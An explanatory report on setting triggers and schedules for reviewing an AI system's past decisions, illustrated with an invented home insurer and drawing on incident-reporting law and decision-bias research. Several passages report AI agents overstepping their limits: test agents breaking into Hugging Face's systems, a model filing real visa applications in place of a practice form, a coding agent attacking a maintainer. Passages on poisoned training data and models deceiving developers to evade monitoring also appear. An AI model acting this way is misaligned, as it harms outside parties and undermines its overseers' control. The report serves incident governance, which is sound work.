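# When to Review an AI System's Past Decisions: Triggers, Intervals, Near Misses and Privacy

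## What a retrospective review is and what can start one

A retrospective review is a structured examination of decisions or actions an AI system has already taken, to find out what happened, why, and what should change. Surgeons hold similar reviews of deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences, and software engineers write postmortems after outages. The volume of decisions makes AI systems harder to review, since a system can make more in a week than its staff could reread in a year. Someone therefore has to decide which events and dates should trigger a review.

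### A system that sorts insurance claims

Suppose a home insurer receives 1,000 claims a month. (The insurer and its figures are invented.) An AI system reads each claim form, the accompanying photographs and invoices, and the customer's policy, then puts the claim in a queue. About 700 claims go to fast payment, and the insurer pays these the same evening unless a member of staff intervenes. About 250 go to a claims handler for ordinary assessment, which takes a week or two. The other 50 go to fraud investigators, who can take two months. For every claim, the system logs what it read, the queue it chose, a short reason and the model version. Handlers override the system about 30 times a month by moving a claim to another queue. Customers can appeal. About twice a month, somebody catches a mistake just before it does harm. Rereading one closed claim properly takes 20 minutes.

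Parts of this are already common. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Letting software pay claims is rarer. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best spoke to US insurance regulators at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to the draft minutes, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Imsirovic said that insurers' use of agentic AI, meaning systems that act rather than only recommend, was mostly in early pilots. Imsirovic's examples of agentic systems that need the strictest controls included one that routes and pays claims. The invented insurer's fast-payment queue is close to that example.

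Suppose a handler reports that the system sent an honest burst-pipe claim to the fraud investigators. The fullest template for reviewing such a case comes from medicine. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a case review for clinical AI that starts with what the system received, what it produced, what a safe output would have been, what the person did with the output, what harm followed or could have followed, and how the problem came to light. Investigators add the model version and the logs if they can get them. The reviewers then trace the whole path from input to consequence, including the screen and the person using it. In the burst-pipe case, they might find that a photograph was too dark to read, that the system treated the darkness as a sign of forgery, and that the handler, who had 90 other claims to clear that day, saw a red fraud label. *Underwriting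 the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, would have them also examine the organisation's own choices. They might find that the insurer had bought a system designed for car claims.

Engineers could not do this alone. Mui and colleagues want a standing group that includes clinical, informatics, safety and operational staff. The insurer's equivalent would be an experienced claims handler, someone who knows the model, and someone responsible for compliance and privacy. The group can ask for the model to be retrained or the prompt reworded, but also for a different screen, an extra check, staff training, a complaint to the vendor, or a ban on using the system for burst pipes. Each review ends with a named owner and a deadline. If logs are missing, the group records that as a weakness to fix.

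The evidence for the template is thin so far. Two clinicians applied its four-part classification to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 judgements, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Their agreement also doesn't show that the template improves patient safety. Mui and colleagues call for trials across institutions.

### Monitoring, incident response and audit

Monitoring tracks events as they happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and provides context for understanding its causes. At the insurer, a dashboard shows the fraud queue growing from 50 claims a month to 80, but not why. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites,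 people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Monitoring and review overlap a little, because some developers also run automated monitors over stored logs periodically. A workable way to tell them apart is that monitoring produces an alert, while a review produces an explanation and a change.

Incident response stops the harm. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes an engineer whose new release took down a critical service. The engineer responded by rolling the release back at once, and the outage lasted four minutes. Working out why thorough testing had missed the fault is a separate job, and Google argues that unless it is done, the same incident can recur indefinitely.

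An audit checks whether a standard was met. An auditor might check whether every override at the insurer has a written reason, as company rules require. If every one does, the insurer passes, even if those reasons show that the system misjudges burst pipes nearly every time. A review starts from what happened, and reviewers may conclude that the rule itself is poor.

Legal and official duties emphasise monitoring and reporting. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires post-market monitoring and serious-incident reports for high-risk systems, while the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for continuous monitoring and risk response. An insurer that does all this will have plenty of records, but someone still has to read them.

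### Four triggers

A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a review when it is met. (Mui and colleagues use the word for something else, the circumstance that exposed a weakness, such as an incomplete medication history.)

The most obvious trigger is a *consequential event*, an event whose actual or possible harm is serious enough to start a review by itself. For example, an insurer would have enough reason to start a review after one case in which its system sent a family's house-fire claim to fraud investigators and the family went seven weeks without money for rent.

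A *correction* is a change that someone else makes to an AI decision, such as an override, a successful appeal or a rollback. For example, an insurer refuses a customer's storm claim, and the customer appeals and wins. The refusal may have done little harm, but a person who read the file has disagreed with the system, and the insurer learns this with almost no extra work.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm, or a more serious incident, but did not. Official bodies differ on what counts as one. At the insurer, staff usually stop two bad payments a month before the evening run, but one month they stop five. Any one of the five might be a fluke, though they may share a *root cause*, an underlying fault behind several events, such as a redesigned form on which the system confuses two account numbers.

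The last trigger is a date. On the first Monday of each quarter, a reviewer reads 50 closed claims drawn at random. This review is meant to catch a *standing condition*, a continuing low-level harm across many people that has no single event to mark it. Suppose the system sends handwritten claims to the slower queue, and each of those customers waits an extra ten days. No customer can see the pattern, so none complains of it. Sidhu and colleagues note, as a related reason to report every incident, that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate. A system can also get worse with no event at all. *Manage*, part of NIST's guidance on AI risk, calls this drift and recommends regular monitoring to catch it.

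An *event-triggered review* begins after a consequential event, a correction or a run of near misses. A *periodic review* begins on a scheduled date or after a set number of decisions, such as every 3,000 claims, whether or not anything went wrong. Google's list of common postmortem triggers contains only events: visible downtime beyond a threshold, any data loss, an engineer's intervention such as a rollback, a slow fix, and a monitoring failure. It includes no scheduled dates or count of near misses. The list is reasonable for outages, which users notice, but would be a poor one to copy for the handwritten claims.

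### Lags and windows

A trigger determines when people review past decisions. How far back they can look depends on three periods that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a vendor's update on 3 March makes the system misread one brand of invoice, and a handler spots the problem on 14 June. The *detection lag*, the time between an event and its discovery, is 103 days for the first misread invoice. The *look-back window*, the stretch of past decisions that the review examines, should reach back at least to 3 March. But suppose the insurer's *retention window*, the time an organisation keeps decision records before deleting them, is 90 days for detailed logs. The law partly determines how long this window may be. On 14 June the oldest surviving log dates from 16 March. The logs for the first 13 days of the fault, covering about 430 claims, have been deleted, so the insurer can no longer use them to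 identify which of those customers it treated wrongly.

### Too late and too often

Any review schedule can fail because the insurer looks too late or never looks. A fault that misroutes 1% of claims affects ten customers a month, so one that begins just after an annual review can affect 120 customers before the next.

The insurer can also review so often that it takes up time and attention and reduces privacy for little benefit. Rereading all 1,000 claims every month would take 333 hours, or two people working full time. A sample of 50 takes about 17 hours. Some event-triggered reviews will also be *false alarms*, started by chance variation and not by a real change in the system. If there are usually two near misses a month, chance alone will occasionally produce a month with five. Sidhu and colleagues describe the burden that frequent alerts put on the people who must check them. Reviews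 probably wear people down in the same way, and a group that has found nothing in eleven reviews in a row may not read the twelfth set of files very closely. Google says that postmortems take time and effort and that it is deliberate about when to write one.

The loss of privacy is easier to overlook because it affects the insurer's customers. A claim file holds bank details, photographs of the inside of someone's home and sometimes medical notes, and another person sees them in every review. *Data minimisation* is the duty to collect, keep and use only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Google keeps anything that might identify a user out of its postmortems. Removing names from the underlying logs gives incomplete protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

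Loosening a trigger reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. If a single near miss is enough to open a review, staff will catch the mixed-up account numbers early, but they will also have to open the files about twice a month for as long as the system runs.

### Why the rule should come before the event

Google advises teams to define their criteria for a postmortem before an incident, so that everyone knows when one is necessary. Imsirovic similarly told the NAIC group that, for predictive models, a company should decide in advance which kinds of change call for another review. Both are advice from practitioners. Psychology offers a better reason to set the criteria early, because two lines of experiments suggest that people who already know how a decision turned out are bad judges of it.

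The older experiments concern *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who read only the description gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those whose description ended by reporting a British victory gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, most of which used false outcomes, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more importance to the fact that British officers "learned caution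 only after sharp reverses."

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The instruction made little difference, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher than students who did not know them. In a third experiment, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not learned the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points.

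These numbers may be less reliable than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three replication attempts. One, with 890 participants, successfully replicated the second experiment, but two lower-profile attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed.

*Outcome bias* is a separate fault, and the evidence for it is stronger. It is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, even when the odds are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a physician who chose a bypass operation for a man of 55, with an 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, twenty students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

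A second experiment, with 41 students, found the same bias and tested whether it arose because a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision. This explained some of the effect when a physician had made the decision, but none that the researchers could detect when the patient had. A third experiment used simple gambles, so that students would not suspect the decision maker of knowing more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 if the gamble paid off and −6.5 if it did not. In a fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should matter, and a smaller gap of 2.9 points remained.

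The first of these studies was tiny, but its result has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people and showed each of them only one ending, so that nobody could copy an earlier answer. The effect was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original.

None of these experiments tested a review schedule, so applying their results to the insurer requires a small inference. If the managers decide after each event whether to review it, they will tend to skip the wrong payment that somebody happened to stop, because it ended well, and to find the burnt-house case both outrageous and obvious. The outcome can't influence a rule that was written beforehand.

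Outcomes are still useful. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decision maker knew, and that results across many similar decisions give some evidence about the odds. A disaster is therefore a good reason to open a claim's file, and outcomes across 1,000 claims a month can show that the system is misjudging a whole class of them. But once the file is open, the reviewer can see in the log nearly all the information the system had, so the outcome of that one claim adds little about whether the decision was sound. Since telling people to disregard an outcome barely works, the insurer would do better to hide the outcome until the reviewer has read the file as it stood on the day of the decision and written down which queue they would have chosen.

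## Which single events should start a review

A *consequential event* is a single event that did serious harm, could plausibly have done serious harm, or belongs to a type that the organisation has decided in advance always to review. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, similarly define an incident as an event that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. The third criterion differs from the first two because the organisation can apply it without measuring harm.

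At the home insurer, the case of the family that went seven weeks without rent money meets the test of actual harm. Suppose instead that the system puts a $90,000 payment for a new roof into the evening run with the wrong account number, and a clerk catches the error at ten to five, before the money goes out. Nobody loses anything, but the event meets the test of possible harm. If an engineer finds that a day of the decision log is missing, the insurer reviews that too, even though nobody knows whether any customer was harmed, because missing logs are on its list of events that start a review.

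### Harm that occurred

Actual harm is the easiest test to defend to a busy manager, provided the threshold uses quantities that staff can look up. DORA, the EU's law on computer failures at financial firms, has thresholds of this kind. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list several of them: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, or a cost above €100,000. A small insurer would need lower numbers for its claims system. It might choose any physical injury, a customer wrongly out of pocket by $5,000, or a wait of more than 30 days for money that pays for housing. (These figures are invented.)

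If the insurer uses this test alone, what it learns depends on luck. The wrong account number on the roof payment leads to a review only if the clerk is at lunch and not at the desk to catch it, even though the system makes the same mistake either way.

The harm may also happen where the organisation can't see it. An insurer knows when it paid a claim but may never hear that the customer took out an expensive loan while waiting. Gomez and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem for AI developers, who might see their model help somebody with a weapon, or discover that someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and never find out what happened next.

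### Harm that was possible

Medicine has a worked method for scoring harm that did not happen. *RCA2* (2015), guidance from the US National Patient Safety Foundation on investigating medical errors, has staff place each event on a grid of severity against probability. They score a close call by the worst outcome that could plausibly have followed. If a nurse spots a tenfold overdose before giving it, the patient is fine, but the event scores as a death. The guidance's example grid, which comes from the US veterans' hospitals, looks like this:

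| How often the event is likely to happen | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in one to two years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (some time in two to five years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (some time in five to thirty years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 3 calls for a full review. Probability affects the score less than the layout suggests, because a catastrophic outcome scores 3 in every row and a minor one never scores above 1.

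For a busy AI system, probability matters even less. The insurer handles 12,000 claims a year, so a fault that affects one claim in 4,000 will recur three times a year, which is enough to count as frequent. Nearly every repeatable fault therefore lands in the top row, where both catastrophic and major outcomes score 3. The insurer could drop the probability scale altogether and review any event whose plausible worst outcome is major. The roof payment would qualify, while a $60 overpayment would not, however often it happened. (Small errors that recur need a different trigger.)

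"Plausible" is harder to define, because with enough imagination a reviewer could link any late payment to a customer's death. One way to judge plausibility is to suppose the single check that worked had been missing, and ask what would ordinarily have happened next. Without the clerk, the $90,000 would have gone to a stranger that evening, and the insurer might not have recovered it.

### Events that always count

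The best-known list of unconditional triggers is in the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations. A government must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whether or not anyone has died. For a longer list of diseases, including cholera and plague, officials first judge whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes.

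Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before anyone has confirmed harm: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. They have in mind stolen model weights and help with biological weapons. An insurer can apply the conditions more loosely when deciding whether to start an internal review. Its list would cover less extreme events, and might include an outsider getting into the system's account, the system paying more than its authorised limit, a gap in the decision log, and one customer's file reaching another customer. Each means that a control the insurer relies on has failed, perhaps for longer than anyone realises.

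Such a list also protects against outcome bias, since staff only have to recognise the event, not judge how badly it turned out. But it has to stay short, because frequent reviews wear people down.

### Running the tests on ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues combined all three tests in one procedure and tried it on real cases. They built it to decide when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a far higher bar than an internal review. The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

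1. Was AI a causal factor, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
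5. Has recognised harm occurred, and has it reached level four or five on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is to escalate the incident, to put other countries on alert, or to discard it.

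| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
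| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the bar for escalation, but a warning to others |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
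| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |
| A linked network seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda | Escalate | Grouped, cross-border and irreversible |

The assessors reached five escalations, two alerts and three discards, but only the espionage campaign escalated as a single event. The other four escalations relied on grouping many small events. Even for the espionage campaign, the assessors must have read one of the conditions for escalation broadly, because a state group misusing a coding tool isn't obviously a case of weapons help, stolen weights or a developer losing control.

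The exercise is better evidence of where such rules fail than of how accurate this one is, because the team that wrote the criteria also judged the cases. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have decided differently.

Of the procedure's results, the one for the school shooting is the least suited to an internal rule. According to the allegation, OpenAI's systems flagged the user's violent conversations and the company did not tell the authorities. The procedure excludes the case at the first question because AI was a possible means of detection and not a cause. For a company deciding what to review, a correct warning that nobody acted on before people died would be among the highest priorities. The test in an internal rule should therefore be whether the system was involved, including by raising a warning that was ignored, and the review should determine whether it was a cause.

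### What the law makes companies report

Gomez and colleagues also found that most legal triggers for reporting an AI incident apply only after harm has occurred. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plainer account of the same work, Gomez and Machado warn that by then it may be too late to intervene.

Gomez and colleagues read the EU's AI Act correctly, going by the wording adopted in 2024. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They treat fundamental rights as a partial exception, since a breach can occur without further injury, but a mistake that a clerk catches in time leads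 to none of the four results.

Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Under this article, the duty to review follows from the duty to report, so an event that doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident creates neither. The home insurer might have no duty under Article 73 even after the house-fire case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims.

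Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The EU's code of practice for them, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report.

California's SB 53 covers the developers of the largest models. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
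- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

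A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Gomez and colleagues are right that only the deception clause applies without confirmed harm, but they cite the wrong part of the law when they write that stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. That wording comes from the section that protects whistleblowers. The reporting duty leaves out property damage, so it is harder to trigger than they suggest. A single injury is enough if a developer has lost control of a model, although they present 50 casualties and $1 billion as the law's thresholds.

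In November 2026, state officials recommended that California expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators would have to act on the proposal for the law to change. Other states have an interest in the outcome. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), notes that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. The report still treats how to sort incident information as an open design choice.

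### The breach that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 deliberately excludes some cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

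Snow has a good case based on the wording. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion of damage, so three of the four definitions don't apply. The fourth, deception, is more arguable. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and it isn't clear that such a test is "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. Even if the test wasn't designed for that, someone would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer could reach either answer, which is a problem for a trigger with a 15-day deadline.

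State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

An incident in which AI agents get into another company's systems should clearly start an internal review. Such agents could plausibly do major harm, and a developer's loss of control should always count as a trigger. The only doubt is whether the incident meets the test of actual harm, which is the test SB 53 mostly uses.

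Because no law required an outside investigation, OpenAI could negotiate the terms of the one it allowed. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, which limited what the public could learn.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that "could" get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means the law would start to test for possible harm, though only for this kind of event.

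US federal agencies went further in October, in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such action counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months, and the department processed none of them. The episode looks very much like a control incident, although it falls far below any injury threshold.

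### How low should the legal bar be?

The research group GovAI wants a lower threshold. Its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace actions to the agent that took them, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Regulators would pilot legal protection for companies that report early, to encourage candour. Developers would have to plan their fixes, and someone would check that they had made them and shared the lessons.

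A lower threshold wouldn't be enough without these other measures. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the EU regime doesn't require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Industry makes the case for a high bar. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, that vague definitions lead each company to report different things, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports because nobody has had time to find the cause. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, and it warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

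The Forum's brief gives no figures on over-reporting, and its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have to write the reports. The worry is still reasonable, since a small state office could get more notices than it can read if companies had to report every odd model output. But it is a weak objection to requiring reports for a short list of serious event types. California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models got out of test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, and an office can read that many reports.

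Gomez and colleagues point out that voluntary channels also have a weakness, because developers hold almost all the early evidence of danger and have the least institutional incentive to report it. The better compromise is probably to require developers to report a few types of event whatever the outcome, and to leave the many minor near misses to voluntary sharing.

### Reporting and reviewing are different decisions

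Much of the argument about thresholds concerns what a company must report to a regulator. Such a report takes officials' time and may expose the company to penalties or lawsuits. The main drawbacks of an internal review are the staff time it takes and some loss of customers' privacy, so its threshold can reasonably be much lower.

Reviews also have to start below the legal reporting threshold because staff often can't tell whether an event meets a legal definition until they have looked into it. If the insurer opened a file only for reportable events, it would have to know whether an event was reportable before investigating it. The deadline adds to the problem because the 15 days under SB 53 run from the discovery of the incident, not from the end of an investigation.

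The threshold for an internal review can be low. Google's list of postmortem triggers includes any data loss or rollback, and anyone with a stake in an event can also request a postmortem. This second rule is worth copying because any list of triggers will leave out some events that should be reviewed.

Even when a company keeps the two decisions separate, managers may avoid opening reviews for fear that the findings will be used against it. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A rule written in advance helps here too, because skipping a required review also leaves an awkward record. The insurer's rule could state that opening a review is not an admission of fault, and have the reviewer decide within the first few days whether the law requires a report.

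### When there are more events than reviewers

If the bar for starting a review is low, an organization may not have the capacity for all the reviews it triggers. Under the 2015 Serious Incident Framework of NHS England, which leads England's health service, hospitals had to investigate every incident that met the definition of serious, normally within 60 working days. NHS England later came to believe that this produced too many investigations and not enough improvement.

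It replaced the framework in 2022 with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, or PSIRF. Each organisation now studies its own record and writes a plan for which kinds of incident it will investigate in depth. It can give others a lighter review, such as a short team discussion soon after the event. Hospitals must still investigate every "never event", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and every death that was more likely than not due to problems in care.

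PSIRF was designed to reduce the number of investigations, so a fall in that number would not show that it works. Better evidence would be a fall in the kinds of incidents hospitals chose to study, without a rise in those they treated lightly.

The design does save the insurer time. Suppose 30 events a year pass one of its three tests, and a full review takes three people half a day each, or 12 hours. Reviewing all 30 in full would take 360 hours, while giving eight a full review and the other 22 an hour each would take 118. The eight would include every event on the always-review list and any that could plausibly have been catastrophic. The rest would come from topics the insurer had picked at the start of the year, such as payments to wrong accounts.

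## Overrides, reversed decisions and complaints as reasons to review

A *correction* is a change that a person makes to an AI system's decision. Few corrections are serious enough to count as consequential events, but there are many of them, and each one means that someone looked at the decision and disagreed.

An *operator override* is the easiest evidence to collect. When a handler at the home insurer moves a burst-pipe claim out of the fraud queue, the log records the move. A *successful appeal* is stronger evidence, because a customer has made the effort to contest the decision and a second person has decided the case again. But if the customer won by sending a plumber's report that the system never had, the original decision may have been reasonable. If the insurer's vendor performs a *rollback*, withdrawing a version of the system, the insurer has reason to doubt every decision that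 version made. A *complaint* is only a request for a correction until someone upholds it. One complaint proves little, but complaints can reach the insurer weeks before its own staff notice a fault.

An override can mean that the system was wrong, that the handler was wrong, or that the case was close enough for two sensible people to put it in different queues. The insurer can find out which by giving the file to three other handlers without showing them the system's choice or the override. If all three choose the fraud queue, the first handler probably made the mistake. If they split, the case was close, and the remedy may be a clearer rule about burst pipes rather than a change to the model. This takes an hour per claim, so the insurer would do it for only a sample of overrides.

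### Counting overrides

A *control chart*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, helps separate a real change from ordinary variation. The user works out how much a count normally varies and investigates only when it goes well outside that range.

The insurer's handlers move about 30 claims a month to another queue. Suppose 10 of those moves are administrative, such as giving a customer the same handler as last time, and 20 are real disagreements with the system. Only the disagreements belong on the chart, so handlers have to give a reason when they move a claim. Twenty disagreements in 1,000 claims give a usual override rate of 2%.

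If every claim has the same 2% chance of an override, independently of the others, the monthly count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. Three standard deviations above the mean of 20 is 33.3, so the rule is to open a review in any month with 34 or more overrides. Chance alone produces such a month about once in 34 years.

The rule detects large changes faster than small ones. If the override rate doubles to 4%, the insurer has about an 85% chance of seeing 34 or more overrides in the first month. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance is only about one in four. The insurer can catch small increases sooner by also opening a review when two months out of any three reach 29 overrides, just over two standard deviations above the average. With both rules, false alarms still occur only about once in 20 years.

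The threshold has to rise and fall with the number of claims. A storm month with 3,000 claims should produce about 60 overrides, which raises the three-standard-deviation threshold to 84. Real counts also vary more than the formula predicts, because it treats claims as independent, while a storm brings in hundreds of similar claims that the system may all misread in the same way. Before adopting 34, the insurer should plot its monthly counts for the last two years. If several months with no known fault went above 34, it needs a higher threshold.

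A very low count is also a reason to review. Three standard deviations below 20 is 6.7, so a month with six overrides is as unusual as one with 34. The system may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading the files.

The chart can only detect changes in the override rate. If the system has misjudged handwritten claims since the insurer installed it, the resulting overrides are already part of the usual 2%.

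### Why a steady count can mislead

Suppose the system misroutes 40 claims a month and handlers catch half of them, which gives the usual 20 overrides. Then an update doubles the errors to 80. In the same month two handlers leave, and the rest, now rushed, catch only a quarter of the errors, so the chart still shows 20 overrides.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to reject it, makes this a realistic scenario. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could consult correct advice from a language model. The other group's advice contained errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The doctors with correct advice averaged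 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggested category was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

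Neither experiment measured overrides in a working office, where people may be more careful because the patients or customers are real, or less careful after hours of doing the same task. Either way, the insurer can't assume that its handlers catch a fixed share of errors.

Appeals miss even more errors. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that people with insurance from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces appealed fewer than 1% of the in-network claims that insurers denied in 2023. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance for older Americans, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance that year, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so this doesn't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Most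 of these decisions may not have involved AI. But if only one wronged customer in a hundred appeals, an insurer should expect just one successful appeal for every 100 bad decisions. It should therefore reread the file after every successful appeal, even though it can wait for the chart before looking into overrides.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to search benefit records for fraud and, in many cases, to find claimants guilty of it without human involvement. A federal appeals court described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true, as it had to at that stage of the case. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so somebody who had lost a job halfway through appeared to have earned wages while drawing benefits. The system then sent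 a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it made a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. The same fault that made the decisions wrong therefore also kept the number of appeals low.

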